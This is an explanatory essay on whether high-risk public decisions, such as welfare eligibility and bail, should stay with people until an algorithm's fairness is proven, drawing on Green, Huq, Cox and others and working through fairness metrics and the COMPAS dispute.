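# Human Decision as the Default in High-Risk Public Decisions Where Algorithmic Fairness Cannot Be Assured

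## What it means to keep a public decision with people

Public authorities in many countries use algorithms to make decisions about individuals. Judges consult scores that estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest, child-protection staff use predictions to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Agencies hope for accuracy and consistency at lower cost, but the record is mixed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points to algorithms with high error rates in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare, and to systems biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes, but also cites evidence that algorithms can make some policy predictions more accurately and fairly than officials do.

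A non-automation default is one way to act under this uncertainty. Under this rule, a person makes a high-risk public decision unless those who want to automate it meet the burden of proving that the system satisfies a stated standard of fairness. If there is doubt about the system, the decision stays with a person, even when there is also doubt about that person. Much of the argument over the rule is about whether it is defensible to treat these doubts differently.

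The system may be a fixed formula that applies written rules to the facts of a case, a statistical model that learns from past cases how strongly each fact predicts an outcome, or a language model that generates text and could summarise a file or draft a decision. Most of the evidence concerns formulas and statistical models. Research on language models in this setting, such as *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), is more recent.

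A decision is high-risk, in the ordinary sense, when an error can cost someone their liberty, income, medical care or custody of a child. The EU AI Act has its own legal definition, which covers assessments of eligibility for essential public assistance. The stakes also depend on the outcome, since wrongly refusing a permit does a different kind of harm from wrongly granting one. Some designs account for this by restricting automated refusals. Finland's land survey authority, according to Maanmittauslaitos' *Automated decision-making*, lets software settle straightforward applications but transfers negative decisions to an officer. *AllotNet* (2026), a research design for ranking households for humanitarian aid, adopts "queue-not-reject" as a hard constraint, meaning the tool may leave a household waiting but may not turn it away.

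### Four arrangements for one benefit claim

Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies to her municipality for welfare benefits. The population register still lists a former partner at her address, and counting his income would put her over the limit.

With no algorithm, a caseworker reads the application, compares it with the register and decides. The office may still use computers to store files and pay benefits, but no software scores the claim or recommends an outcome. The caseworker can telephone the woman and ask who lives with her, but can also overlook the discrepancy or disbelieve her, and having a person decide does not by itself prevent either.

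Under decision support, software produces a score or recommendation and an official makes the decision. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined one such tool, Avola, in a Dutch municipality. Avola is a rule engine that applies welfare law as a set of coded rules. Legal experts validate the rules, and caseworkers consult the result when they assess eligibility. In the woman's case, the rules could be correct and the recommendation still wrong because the address is out of date. The error would be caught only if the caseworker noticed it. De Troya and colleagues presented this failure as a hypothetical scenario, so it is not evidence that the municipality has refused anyone in this way. A legal adviser in the study pointed out that the municipality's public description of Avola stresses the caseworker's final say without showing the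 conditions in which caseworkers exercise it. Those conditions might include time pressure or having to justify a disagreement with Avola to quality-assurance staff.

In a fully automated decision with human review on request, the software applies the rules and the refusal takes effect. A person judges the case only if the woman objects. Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, labels its automated decisions as such and includes instructions for an appeal. Varma's *Automated decision-making*, from a Finnish pension insurer, describes the applicant's ability to demand rectification as a condition of automating. This protection leaves the woman to work out that the register caused the refusal and then appeal, possibly with no income in the meantime. Green observes that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so, and that the harm may already have happened by the time a remedy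 arrives.

Full automation without review begins with the same refusal, and at first the woman would see no difference. But no official then has the duty or the power to reopen her claim, so she would have to find a remedy outside the agency, for instance in court, if one exists.

People often call several of these arrangements "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) consider the phrase too vague to be useful in practice. One of the design questions they would ask instead is whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or acts only when a person tells it to. Under decision support, the woman's claim stays open until the caseworker acts, whereas under automation with review, the refusal stands until somebody stops it. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) makes the same distinction and does not count a result as automated decision-making if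 software prepares a draft and an officer verifies and finalises it.

The same rule engine, such as Avola, could serve in any of the three arrangements that use an algorithm. This fits the premise of *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) that the function of an algorithmic system is an institutional outcome and not a technical property. An agency therefore has to describe what its staff do, and not only its software, to show whether a decision rests with people.

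Even that may not keep the decision with people, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The bias includes both acting on a machine's mistaken advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If a caseworker has the formal final say but nearly always accepts the recommendation, the claimant will find the process hard to distinguish from one with no caseworker.

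### Why an oversight rule and a non-automation rule differ

Human oversight is a person's power and duty to understand, question, override or stop a system in use, so a law that requires oversight assumes that the system is in use. Green collected 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". They generally let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person has some role. Green objects that this condition is too easy to meet. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add a nominal reviewer, whose presence then makes a poor algorithm look acceptable.

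A non-automation default may exclude the algorithm altogether, depending on how one reads "a person decides". On a narrow reading, the rule bars only fully automated decisions, and the Dutch municipality could keep Avola without proving it fair. On a broad reading, it also bars decision support, because automation bias can lead a caseworker to follow a recommendation that nobody has shown to be fair. The narrow reading is easier to apply, but it does not cover the tools that judges and caseworkers encounter most often.

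Green's own proposal comes closest to the broad reading. It replaces reliance on human oversight with institutional oversight, in which a reviewer considers whether an agency may use an algorithm at all before the agency uses it on anyone. The reviewer rejects any use that crosses a red line, such as violating human rights. For other uses, the reviewer weighs how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Only people should make a decision that needs much discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy, while a trustworthy algorithm may make a decision that needs little discretion largely or wholly by itself. In the two mixed cases, people decide alone by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

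The need for discretion is a reason to keep a decision with people, separate from concerns about fairness, and Finland's rules rest on it alone. Those rules, in force since May 2023, allow automation where a matter needs no case-by-case consideration. Kela says it automates decisions only where the issues are completely indisputable and does not base them on machine learning or statistical models. It also says an employee always decides matters that require deliberation. Under that policy, the woman's claim should go to an employee because its addresses conflict, provided that a person or system detects the conflict.

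The Finnish test still leaves room for much automation. Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an unofficial translation of Finnish plain-language news, reports that Kela plans to raise the share of automated decisions from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, with an information system that costs almost 600 million euros. The same report cites social assistance as a discretionary benefit that the law does not allow Kela to automate fully. Yet since 1 June 2026 Kela has automatically refused one type of bill within social assistance, the charge for a health appointment that the patient neither attended nor cancelled. The formal decision to adopt the procedure, Kela's *toimeentulotuen laskun automaattinen hylkääminen ja päätöksen antaminen*, rests on a data protection impact assessment, a description of the processing, and documents on quality assurance and control. The list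 includes no separate comparison of errors between groups of claimants. When Kela adopted the procedure, it made a single judgment for all claimants about whether such a bill ever deserves a closer look.

### What would count as assurance of fairness

To show that a system treats groups fairly, an agency first has to count its errors. Suppose that 100 people receive a benefit and a system flags the claims that it predicts to be incorrect. A confusion matrix sets those predictions against the truth:

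| | Claim incorrect | Claim correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome being predicted, here 10 of 100, or 10 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without that outcome whom the system wrongly flagged, here 12 of the 90 with correct claims, or about 13 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system missed, here 2 of the 10 with incorrect claims, or 20 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who had correct claims, here 12 of 20, or 60 percent. An agency and its critic could therefore both be right when the agency reports that the system leaves 87 percent of correct claims alone and the critic replies that most of its flags are mistaken.

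Each of these figures can differ between men and women, or between citizens and migrants. Predictive parity means that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. In the example a flag is right 40 percent of the time, so predictive parity would require 40 percent in each group. Where base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy predictive parity and also equalise both error rates. This conflict came to public attention with COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. A "stated standard of fairness" must therefore name the measure, the groups and the largest gap the agency will tolerate. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) cites a survey that lists 20 definitions for yes-or-no predictions alone, so choosing one is a substantive decision for which someone must be accountable.

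The columns of the matrix also depend on knowing which claims were really incorrect, and often nobody knows. Buyl and De Bie give the example of policing data that record arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one group more heavily, its arrest figures will overstate its offending relative to other groups, and any error rate calculated from them will be distorted too. A benefits agency has a similar problem if it mostly investigates claims its system has flagged. Comparing groups also requires data on ethnicity, disability or other traits that people may have good reason not to disclose. And a system can pass a fairness test by sex and another by skin colour while still disadvantaging darker-skinned women.

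Fairness is also statistically harder to assess for small groups. If nine members of a minority have correct claims, one additional wrong flag raises that group's false positive rate by 11 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, replaces fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to group size, and describes a "no-power zone" in which there are too few data to reject the assumption that the system is fair. An ordinary audit might let such a system go ahead because it found no violation, but the system would fail under a non-automation default, which requires assurance that it is fair. If applied strictly to every small group, this default could rule out almost any system.

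Agencies do not always get far enough to face these problems. De Troya and colleagues report that, in response to a question about error metrics for Avola, the Dutch municipality's impact assessment form stated that error is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They found no evidence of rights violations in the document, but such an answer could not meet a burden of proof.

An agency can draw up the same matrix for its caseworkers, which makes the rule's asymmetry between people and algorithms uncomfortable. Buyl and De Bie stress that many of the limits they identify apply to fairness itself, not only to AI. An absolute standard, such as a maximum gap in false positive rates, may exclude a system that is fairer than the office it would replace. A comparative standard avoids this, but the agency must first measure the fairness of its own staff.

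### Who must supply the assurance, and what happens until then

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) places the burden on the company that develops the system. A high-risk product is unlawful until its provider shows that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) calls this "unlawfulness by default". Green places the burden on the public agency, which must publish a written justification and obtain approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. One model is the 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

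Both are probably necessary, because the provider knows the model and its training data, but only the agency can find out how its caseworkers respond to the output. A fair score can still lead to unfair decisions if caseworkers follow the algorithm's recommendation for some claimants and override it for others. Green therefore wants experiments before adoption, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and a record of overrides afterwards to check for racial disparities.

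People make the decision until the algorithm's fairness can be assured, but agencies can still change the existing procedure. Green notes that officials' discretion already has limits and that agencies have other ways to reform. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), based on a study of child welfare, advises agencies that cannot manage an algorithm's trade-offs to consider non-algorithmic ways to streamline procedures and support staff.

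One compromise is to automate only the cases in which the system has high confidence and send the rest to a person. A jointly written chapter of Ferrara's thesis describes this option as underdeveloped. It saves labour, but a confident decision can still be unfair. A rule engine that reads an outdated address would not flag the case as uncertain, so it would refuse the woman's claim without sending it to a person.

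Assurance can also lapse. Buyl and De Bie point out that the population a system is used on may drift away from the data its developers tested it on, so that fairness measurements made before deployment no longer hold. The default would then return the decisions to caseworkers, which is possible only if the agency still employs enough of them.

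## The dispute over a right to a human decision

Legal scholars mostly argue about this rule under another name, the right to a human decision. A non-automation default is a duty on the agency that applies whether or not anyone complains, while a right belongs to the person the decision is about, who may have to claim it. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three main forms: contesting an algorithm's decision before a human reviewer, opting out so that a person decides instead, and barring machines from certain kinds of decision. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of this right, though the paper notes that their proposals have received little public attention.

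The form of the right matters a great deal to someone like the woman whose register entry still lists a former partner. A right to contest helps her only after the refusal, and only if she uses it. To benefit from opting out, she would need some reason to distrust the software when she applies. Under exclusion, she doesn't have to do anything. The non-automation default is a conditional exclusion, which ends when the agency proves the system fair, so an objection to appeals may not apply to it. All three forms depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's, and the ICML paper warns that hybrid decision-makers will make this even harder.

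### The premise the default needs

The argument for the default runs as follows:

1. A public authority should not make high-risk decisions through a process that nobody has shown to meet a stated standard of fairness.
2. Nobody has shown that this algorithm meets the standard.
3. The authority should therefore not let the algorithm decide.
4. Someone has to decide, and the only alternative is a person.
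5. A person should therefore decide.

Premise 1 covers every process, including decisions by caseworkers. If nobody has shown that caseworkers meet the standard either, premise 1 excludes them too, and no one is left to decide. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add either that the human process meets the standard the algorithm fails, or that it is fair to hold people to a different standard.

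*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is the most detailed critique of the right. Huq warns against assuming that human decisions are fairer. He argues that returning decisions to people does not cure unequal errors, because people can make more mistakes overall while the inequality stays the same.

Suppose that two groups each contain 1,000 people with valid claims. An algorithm wrongly refuses 20 people in one group and 40 in the other, while caseworkers wrongly refuse 50 and 70. The gap is two percentage points either way. If the agency tolerates a gap of only one point and tests only the algorithm, the claims go to the caseworkers by default. Sixty more people are then wrongly refused, and 30 of them belong to the group that was already worse off.

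Huq mentions a case in which returning to human judgment led to worse results, although it concerned water pipes. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective pipes after community pressure. The human process that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

Defenders of a right to a human decision who cannot show that human staff are fairer than an algorithm need another reason to hold the two to different standards. One possible reason is that a machine repeats its errors across thousands of cases. Another is that a named official can hear a person out, give reasons and take responsibility.

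### Errors that repeat

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the inference that machines will decide better because people decide badly. They argue that an algorithm applies its bias more widely and consistently than people can, whereas human inconsistency can lessen the harm.

Scale alone does not establish a right to a human decision. If software had the average bias of a whole office of caseworkers, the expected number of wrong refusals would be the same. The number would rise if the software had the bias of the worst caseworker. For example, if one of 20 caseworkers who handle 500 claims each distrusts single mothers, that prejudice reaches 500 claims, while the same prejudice in software would reach all 10,000.

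Software would change who suffers the errors. A single mother whom one caseworker turns away may succeed with another, but software that refused her once would refuse her every time she applied with the same facts. This is why Solove and Matsumi write that complete consistency can be oppressive if it systematically disfavours certain people.

However, consistency also makes a bias easier to correct. Huq points out that an agency can reform a machine centrally, whereas biased judgment spread across many officials is harder to remedy. Human inconsistency also protects no one if the caseworkers share a prejudice or follow the same bad office practice. The argument from repetition is a good reason to limit how many people an unproven system can reach, for example through a small trial like the one Amsterdam ran before it returned to caseworkers, but it does not show that caseworkers are fair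 enough to decide the remaining cases.

### Huq's four justifications

Much of Huq's inquiry concerns whether an official's attention makes the difference. He begins by narrowing the right. People choose an algorithm's training data, inputs and goal, so every machine decision already has some human involvement. A meaningful right must therefore require human judgment after the algorithm has classified a particular person. He also limits the discussion to high-volume decisions with enough historical data for useful predictions. These decisions include welfare eligibility, bail and sentencing, but the limit excludes many matters that courts now settle at trial.

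**Accuracy.** If people made fewer errors than machines, that could justify a right to a human decision. Huq thinks the evidence usually suggests that machines make fewer errors on tasks either can perform. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which replacing judges' decisions with algorithmic ones could have cut the share of released people who reoffended from 20 to 10 percent. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether anyone can predict violence by an individual. He also notes that US law guarantees a process that keeps the overall risk of error acceptable, rather than a correct decision for each person.

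**The interests of the person.** People may value taking part in a decision even if their participation does not change the result. Huq doubts that this requires a human decision-maker. In mass systems such as welfare, a hurried hearing before an official who may dislike the applicant can itself be an indignity, and some people might prefer a machine that does not judge them. An applicant may also hope for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so Huq does not see how it could support a right.

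A stronger version of the argument is that taking part can correct mistakes. Huq's main example, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that Taylor should have had a right to have someone do this from the start.

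Huq replies that a rule has to be judged by all the cases it affects. Reviewers introduce errors as well as removing them. Huq treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. He also cites two studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

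Huq argues that limiting review to people who have lost does not solve the problem. Wealth, knowledge and social class may predict who appeals better than the merits do, and a reviewer cannot easily tell an honest appellant from a dishonest one. Each undeserved success does harm, for example by using up a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. Many legal rules also fix in advance which facts are relevant, so a new reason would make no difference. If an algorithm lacks important data, Huq would rather improve it for everyone than correct its decisions only for those who complain.

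These replies are less convincing in a case like Taylor's. She disputed a fact that the rule already treated as relevant, rather than asking anyone to consider an unusual reason, and the woman with the outdated register entry would do the same. An error count also doesn't show how serious each error is, since an undeserved payment costs the agency money while a wrong refusal can leave someone without a home. Individual challenges can also expose a fault that affects many others. Tammy Dobbs, for example, lost half her medical assistance because an algorithm ignored one of her health conditions, and only a lawsuit uncovered the error. Huq accepts that individual review may help diagnose wider problems, but he prefers audits as the main safeguard.

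His evidence on overrides concerns officials who had a score or guideline and departed from it. It is a reason to doubt mixed arrangements, but it is less relevant to caseworkers who decide without an algorithm, as the broad reading of the default requires.

**The character of the state's action.** Another argument for the right is that the state owes people reasoned decisions that treat them as individuals, whatever the outcome. Huq responds that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that an algorithm does have reasons, which its designers supplied earlier. He also rejects the assumption that machines generalise while people look at the individual, because machines can use individual information and human judgment routinely relies on generalisations.

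Huq makes a partial exception for findings about the past. If the state punishes someone because of statistics about people like them, the punishment does not depend on what that person did, so it gives them no reason to behave well. He thinks this matters little at present because most government algorithms make predictions. It would matter a good deal if a welfare agency treated a prediction of fraud as proof of fraud.

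**Wider effects.** Automation makes it cheaper for the state to exercise power, encourages officials to trust machines too readily and favours organisations that hold a lot of data. It may also stop the law from developing as officials meet new situations. Huq sympathises with several of these concerns but doubts that scattered individuals could correct an imbalance of power by each claiming a right. His objection is fair against rights to appeal or opt out, but much weaker against a default, which binds the agency even if no one claims anything.

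### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq would still not use machines where there is too little historical data, where nothing measurable can stand in for what the agency cares about, or where the decision has an ethical component. For other decisions, he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the machine would have to avoid relying on flawed training data and meet common industry standards of performance. He does not specify exactly when an algorithm satisfies due process, privacy and equality, and leaves that question to later work.

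Coglianese, in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), restates the idea as a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Lobel, in *Automation Rights* (2024), finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more strongly on a human in the loop as the stakes rise, given the evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. This point bears directly on the default, which applies only to high-risk decisions, because high stakes are a reason to use a machine if it really does make fewer serious errors.

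Huq and a defender of the default both want proof of quality, and they disagree mainly about what to do until they have it. Huq says that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed, but he would repair them because the people who would replace them are flawed as well. Someone still has to decide claims during the repair. If a court found a tool badly calibrated and ordered the agency to stop using it, the work would go back to caseworkers, as the default would have required from the beginning. Under Huq's right, that would happen only after the tool had decided some people's cases and one of them had sued.

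The reference to industry standards is another weakness. If most vendors sell poor risk scores, a poor risk score meets the common standard.

### Questions without a correct answer

Calling one decision better than another also assumes a standard for judging them. Solove and Matsumi accept that a court can be right or wrong about whether a defendant committed a crime, but they deny that a sentence can be accurate in the same way, since its proper length depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm may estimate the risk of reoffending, but it cannot determine how much that risk should count. The estimate is also hard to check, because the sentence itself affects whether the person reoffends.

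Solove and Matsumi add that automated decisions give too much weight to whatever an agency can easily quantify. Details that do not fit into a database are left out, and officials may then attach too much importance to the ones that remain. The same risk arises when officials make the decision with an algorithm's score in front of them, so Solove and Matsumi also reject the "Better Together Argument", the hope that people and machines will combine their strengths. They do not claim that people decide well, and they accept that more automation might improve some outcomes. Their case is strongest for decisions such as sentencing, and weaker for a benefit that depends on income and household size, where the legislature has already settled most of the value questions.

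Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, criticizes both camps. She starts with the argument that only people can properly explain their decisions. Its supporters want what she calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. Modern machine learning often cannot give such explanations, and Cox argues that good judges often do not give them either.

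Cox's argument depends on normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain after every fact is known. A judge may find several theories of how to decide a case plausible without being sure of any. The rational course is to weigh them all, but the written opinion typically does not show this. The opinion then differs from the judge's actual reasoning, even though the judge is honest and has done nothing improper. Cox concludes that a machine's failure to give an explanation that matches how it reached its decision is no reason to prefer a judge.

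A simpler explanation still has value. A letter telling the woman that her former partner's income put her over the limit would let her correct the mistake, even if it didn't describe all of the decision-maker's thinking. But a rule engine can produce that letter too, so meeting this modest need for reasons does not require a person.

Cox then applies the same uncertainty to the argument for a better decision, with Huq as her main example. An agency that is unsure what "better" means cannot simply pick the most plausible view and build it into a machine. She gives two cases to show why:

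- A judge is 51 percent confident in a theory that permits a ruling for either side and 49 percent confident in one that requires a ruling for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is safe on both theories. A machine that follows only the likelier theory might rule for the defendant and run a needless 49 percent risk of error.
- A judge is 90 percent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and 10 percent confident in one on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. A machine built on the likelier theory rules for the defendant, and ignores how much is at stake if that theory is wrong.

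In the second case, suppose the minor mistake has a seriousness of 1 and the huge one 50. When seriousness is multiplied by probability, ruling for the plaintiff scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and ruling for the defendant scores 0.1 × 50 = 5. The plaintiff should therefore win, even though the theory that favors the plaintiff is less likely. Cox cautions that real theories may not share a scale for comparing how serious mistakes are, and she does not claim to have a general solution.

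Cox asks instead how much should be decided at once, which she calls the scope of choice. A driver may sensibly adopt a rule never to swerve for squirrels, because there is no time to deliberate on the road. The rule works badly for kangaroos, but a car that handles squirrels well may still be the better choice overall. Hard cases are part of a court's job, so a narrower choice, made case by case, may suit courts better. Standard AI systems impose a broad choice because their designers fix the rules or the objective beforehand. Cox thinks newer systems, designed to be unsure of their goals and to ask people questions, might be able to work with a narrower one.

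Her argument also creates a difficulty for the default. Whoever chooses the fairness measure a system must satisfy settles a contested value question for every future claimant. Caseworkers who follow written rules also apply choices someone made earlier, so this problem is not unique to machines. Her argument still suggests that passing a fairness test may not be enough. If a decision depends on value questions that ought to stay open, a person may need to make it even when the system's error rates are very low.

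### Moving the burden of proof

If a general right to a human decision is hard to justify, one response is to regulate agencies instead. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has achieved none of its aims, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity. He calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency, since a human in the loop cannot do this alone. Green surveys human oversight policies, reaches a similar view, and proposes a specific alternative.

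The 41 documents in Green's survey include laws and bills, official guidance, and material on two controversial kinds of US tool: criminal justice risk assessments and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child neglect. Green read each document for its central principle of oversight. He counts as oversight only human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, such as a judge's choice whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. The survey covers what policymakers ask of overseers, and he uses separate research to assess whether overseers can do it.

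He finds two flaws in the policies. First, people cannot reliably perform the oversight expected of them, according to the great majority of studies, including experiments in which people review an algorithm's advice. Second, because the policies still treat oversight as a safeguard, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they discuss the evidence, they usually express doubts about it.

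The second flaw also weakens the claim that a named official can take responsibility. Green warns that vendors and agencies can shift the blame for an algorithm's harms onto frontline staff. A caseworker with little time and no access to the model may have her name on a decision she could not realistically have changed. Holding her responsible does little for the claimant and lets the people who bought the system escape scrutiny. The claim is more convincing if the caseworker makes the decision herself and has the time and authority to investigate.

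Green rejects both a complete ban on government algorithms and the removal of human oversight without a replacement. He proposes a two-stage process of institutional oversight, in which an agency first justifies the algorithm in writing and the public then approves the justification. The justification must include evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any planned human oversight works.

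When the evidence is missing or unclear, an ordinary oversight policy still lets the agency use the tool, and claimants, journalists or courts generally have to find the harm afterwards. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to go without the tool, which gives it a reason to carry out the tests.

It makes sense for the agency to bear the burden of proving that an algorithm is fair, because it is the party able to produce the proof. It controls the records, chooses when to introduce the system and can pay for a trial, while a claimant can do none of these things. This is probably the best available reason for treating people and algorithms differently at the start, and it does not require claiming that caseworkers are fairer than algorithms.

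It is a weaker reason for treating them differently indefinitely. In the example of the two groups, caseworkers wrongly refused twice as many people as the algorithm did, and each month spent waiting for approval would add more wrongful refusals. Green's requirement that an algorithm improve on human decisions helps, because the agency has to measure how well its staff decide to make the comparison. But his proposal does not require the same public approval for the existing human process, so an agency that never proposes an algorithm could avoid examining its own decisions.

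### What affected people think

Some of the case for human decisions rests on what people want, but the evidence that they want human decisions is less direct than it sounds. Huq mentions a 2018 Accenture survey in which a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. A doctor on a video call is also a person, so this does not show a preference for people over algorithms. Huq also quotes 2018 research by Binns and colleagues in which some people found the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data unfair. Green cites that research and a study by Lee as evidence that people regard algorithmic decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

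Being heard may also make people more likely to obey the law. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links compliance to having had the chance to speak to an official, although Huq notes that later work has challenged the evidence.

Benefit claimants have more at stake in welfare decisions than the general public. In a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, some of whom were claiming benefits, whether they would accept AI that made welfare decisions faster but less accurately. The public as a whole tolerated a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed. Claimants were less willing to accept AI, and people who did not claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be.

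Such findings measure acceptance, and people can trust a process that treats them unfairly. Preferences may also change. Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation, and Coglianese's essay suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. For now, though, the gap between claimants and everyone else is a problem for Green's second stage. If most of the public will never depend on a welfare algorithm, they may approve it because they wrongly believe that claimants would agree.

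## The COMPAS risk score and conflicting tests of fairness

An agency can prove that a system is fair only if there is an agreed test of fairness. The dispute over COMPAS shows how hard it is to agree on one. Two analyses of the same scores reached opposite conclusions about racial bias, and the arithmetic in both was sound.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool from the US company Northpointe, now called equivant. It estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending on scales from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, reported that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula includes factors such as education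 and employment, but the company keeps the exact calculation secret.

ProPublica found that courts across the United States have used risk scores like COMPAS at every stage of a criminal case, starting with setting the bond amount. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial, and judges in Wisconsin have consulted it at sentencing.

### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

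ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people with enough follow-up and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

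| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of flags that were right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were far more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, ProPublica still found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. The disparity grew when ProPublica counted only high scores,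 as some critics thought it should: Black defendants were then three times as likely to be falsely rated high risk.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies an important data-processing error in the samples ProPublica built to study two-year reoffending, so the exact figures, including the base rates, call for some caution. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* infers parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data and contradicts some of ProPublica's claims about its contents. This disagreement does not affect the counts in the table, which only compare final scores with later arrests. The article also suggests that errors in computing COMPAS scores may be common, which would be a serious problem for defendants of any race.

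Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test and should have checked for predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, in the Broward data, COMPAS met this condition at the cut-off ProPublica had used and at higher ones. ProPublica's own figures also support this, since 63 percent of flags were correct for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

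ProPublica looked at the defendants who did not reoffend and counted how many COMPAS had flagged, which is what matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. Northpointe looked at the defendants COMPAS had flagged and counted how many reoffended, which is what a judge looking at a score needs to know.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the disparity ProPublica found follows from the parity Northpointe defended, once the base rates differ. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The relationship between them takes three steps to derive:

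1. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The system misses a share FNR of them, so it makes *pN* × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags. Each correct flag therefore comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average, and the number of wrong flags is *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend. *N* cancels out.

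The result is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. In both groups, 60 percent of flags are right and the system misses 40 percent of the people who reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
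| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

The system flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in both. Because Group A has more reoffenders, it receives more correct flags and, at the same level of reliability, more wrong ones. Those wrong flags are spread over fewer people who would not have reoffended.

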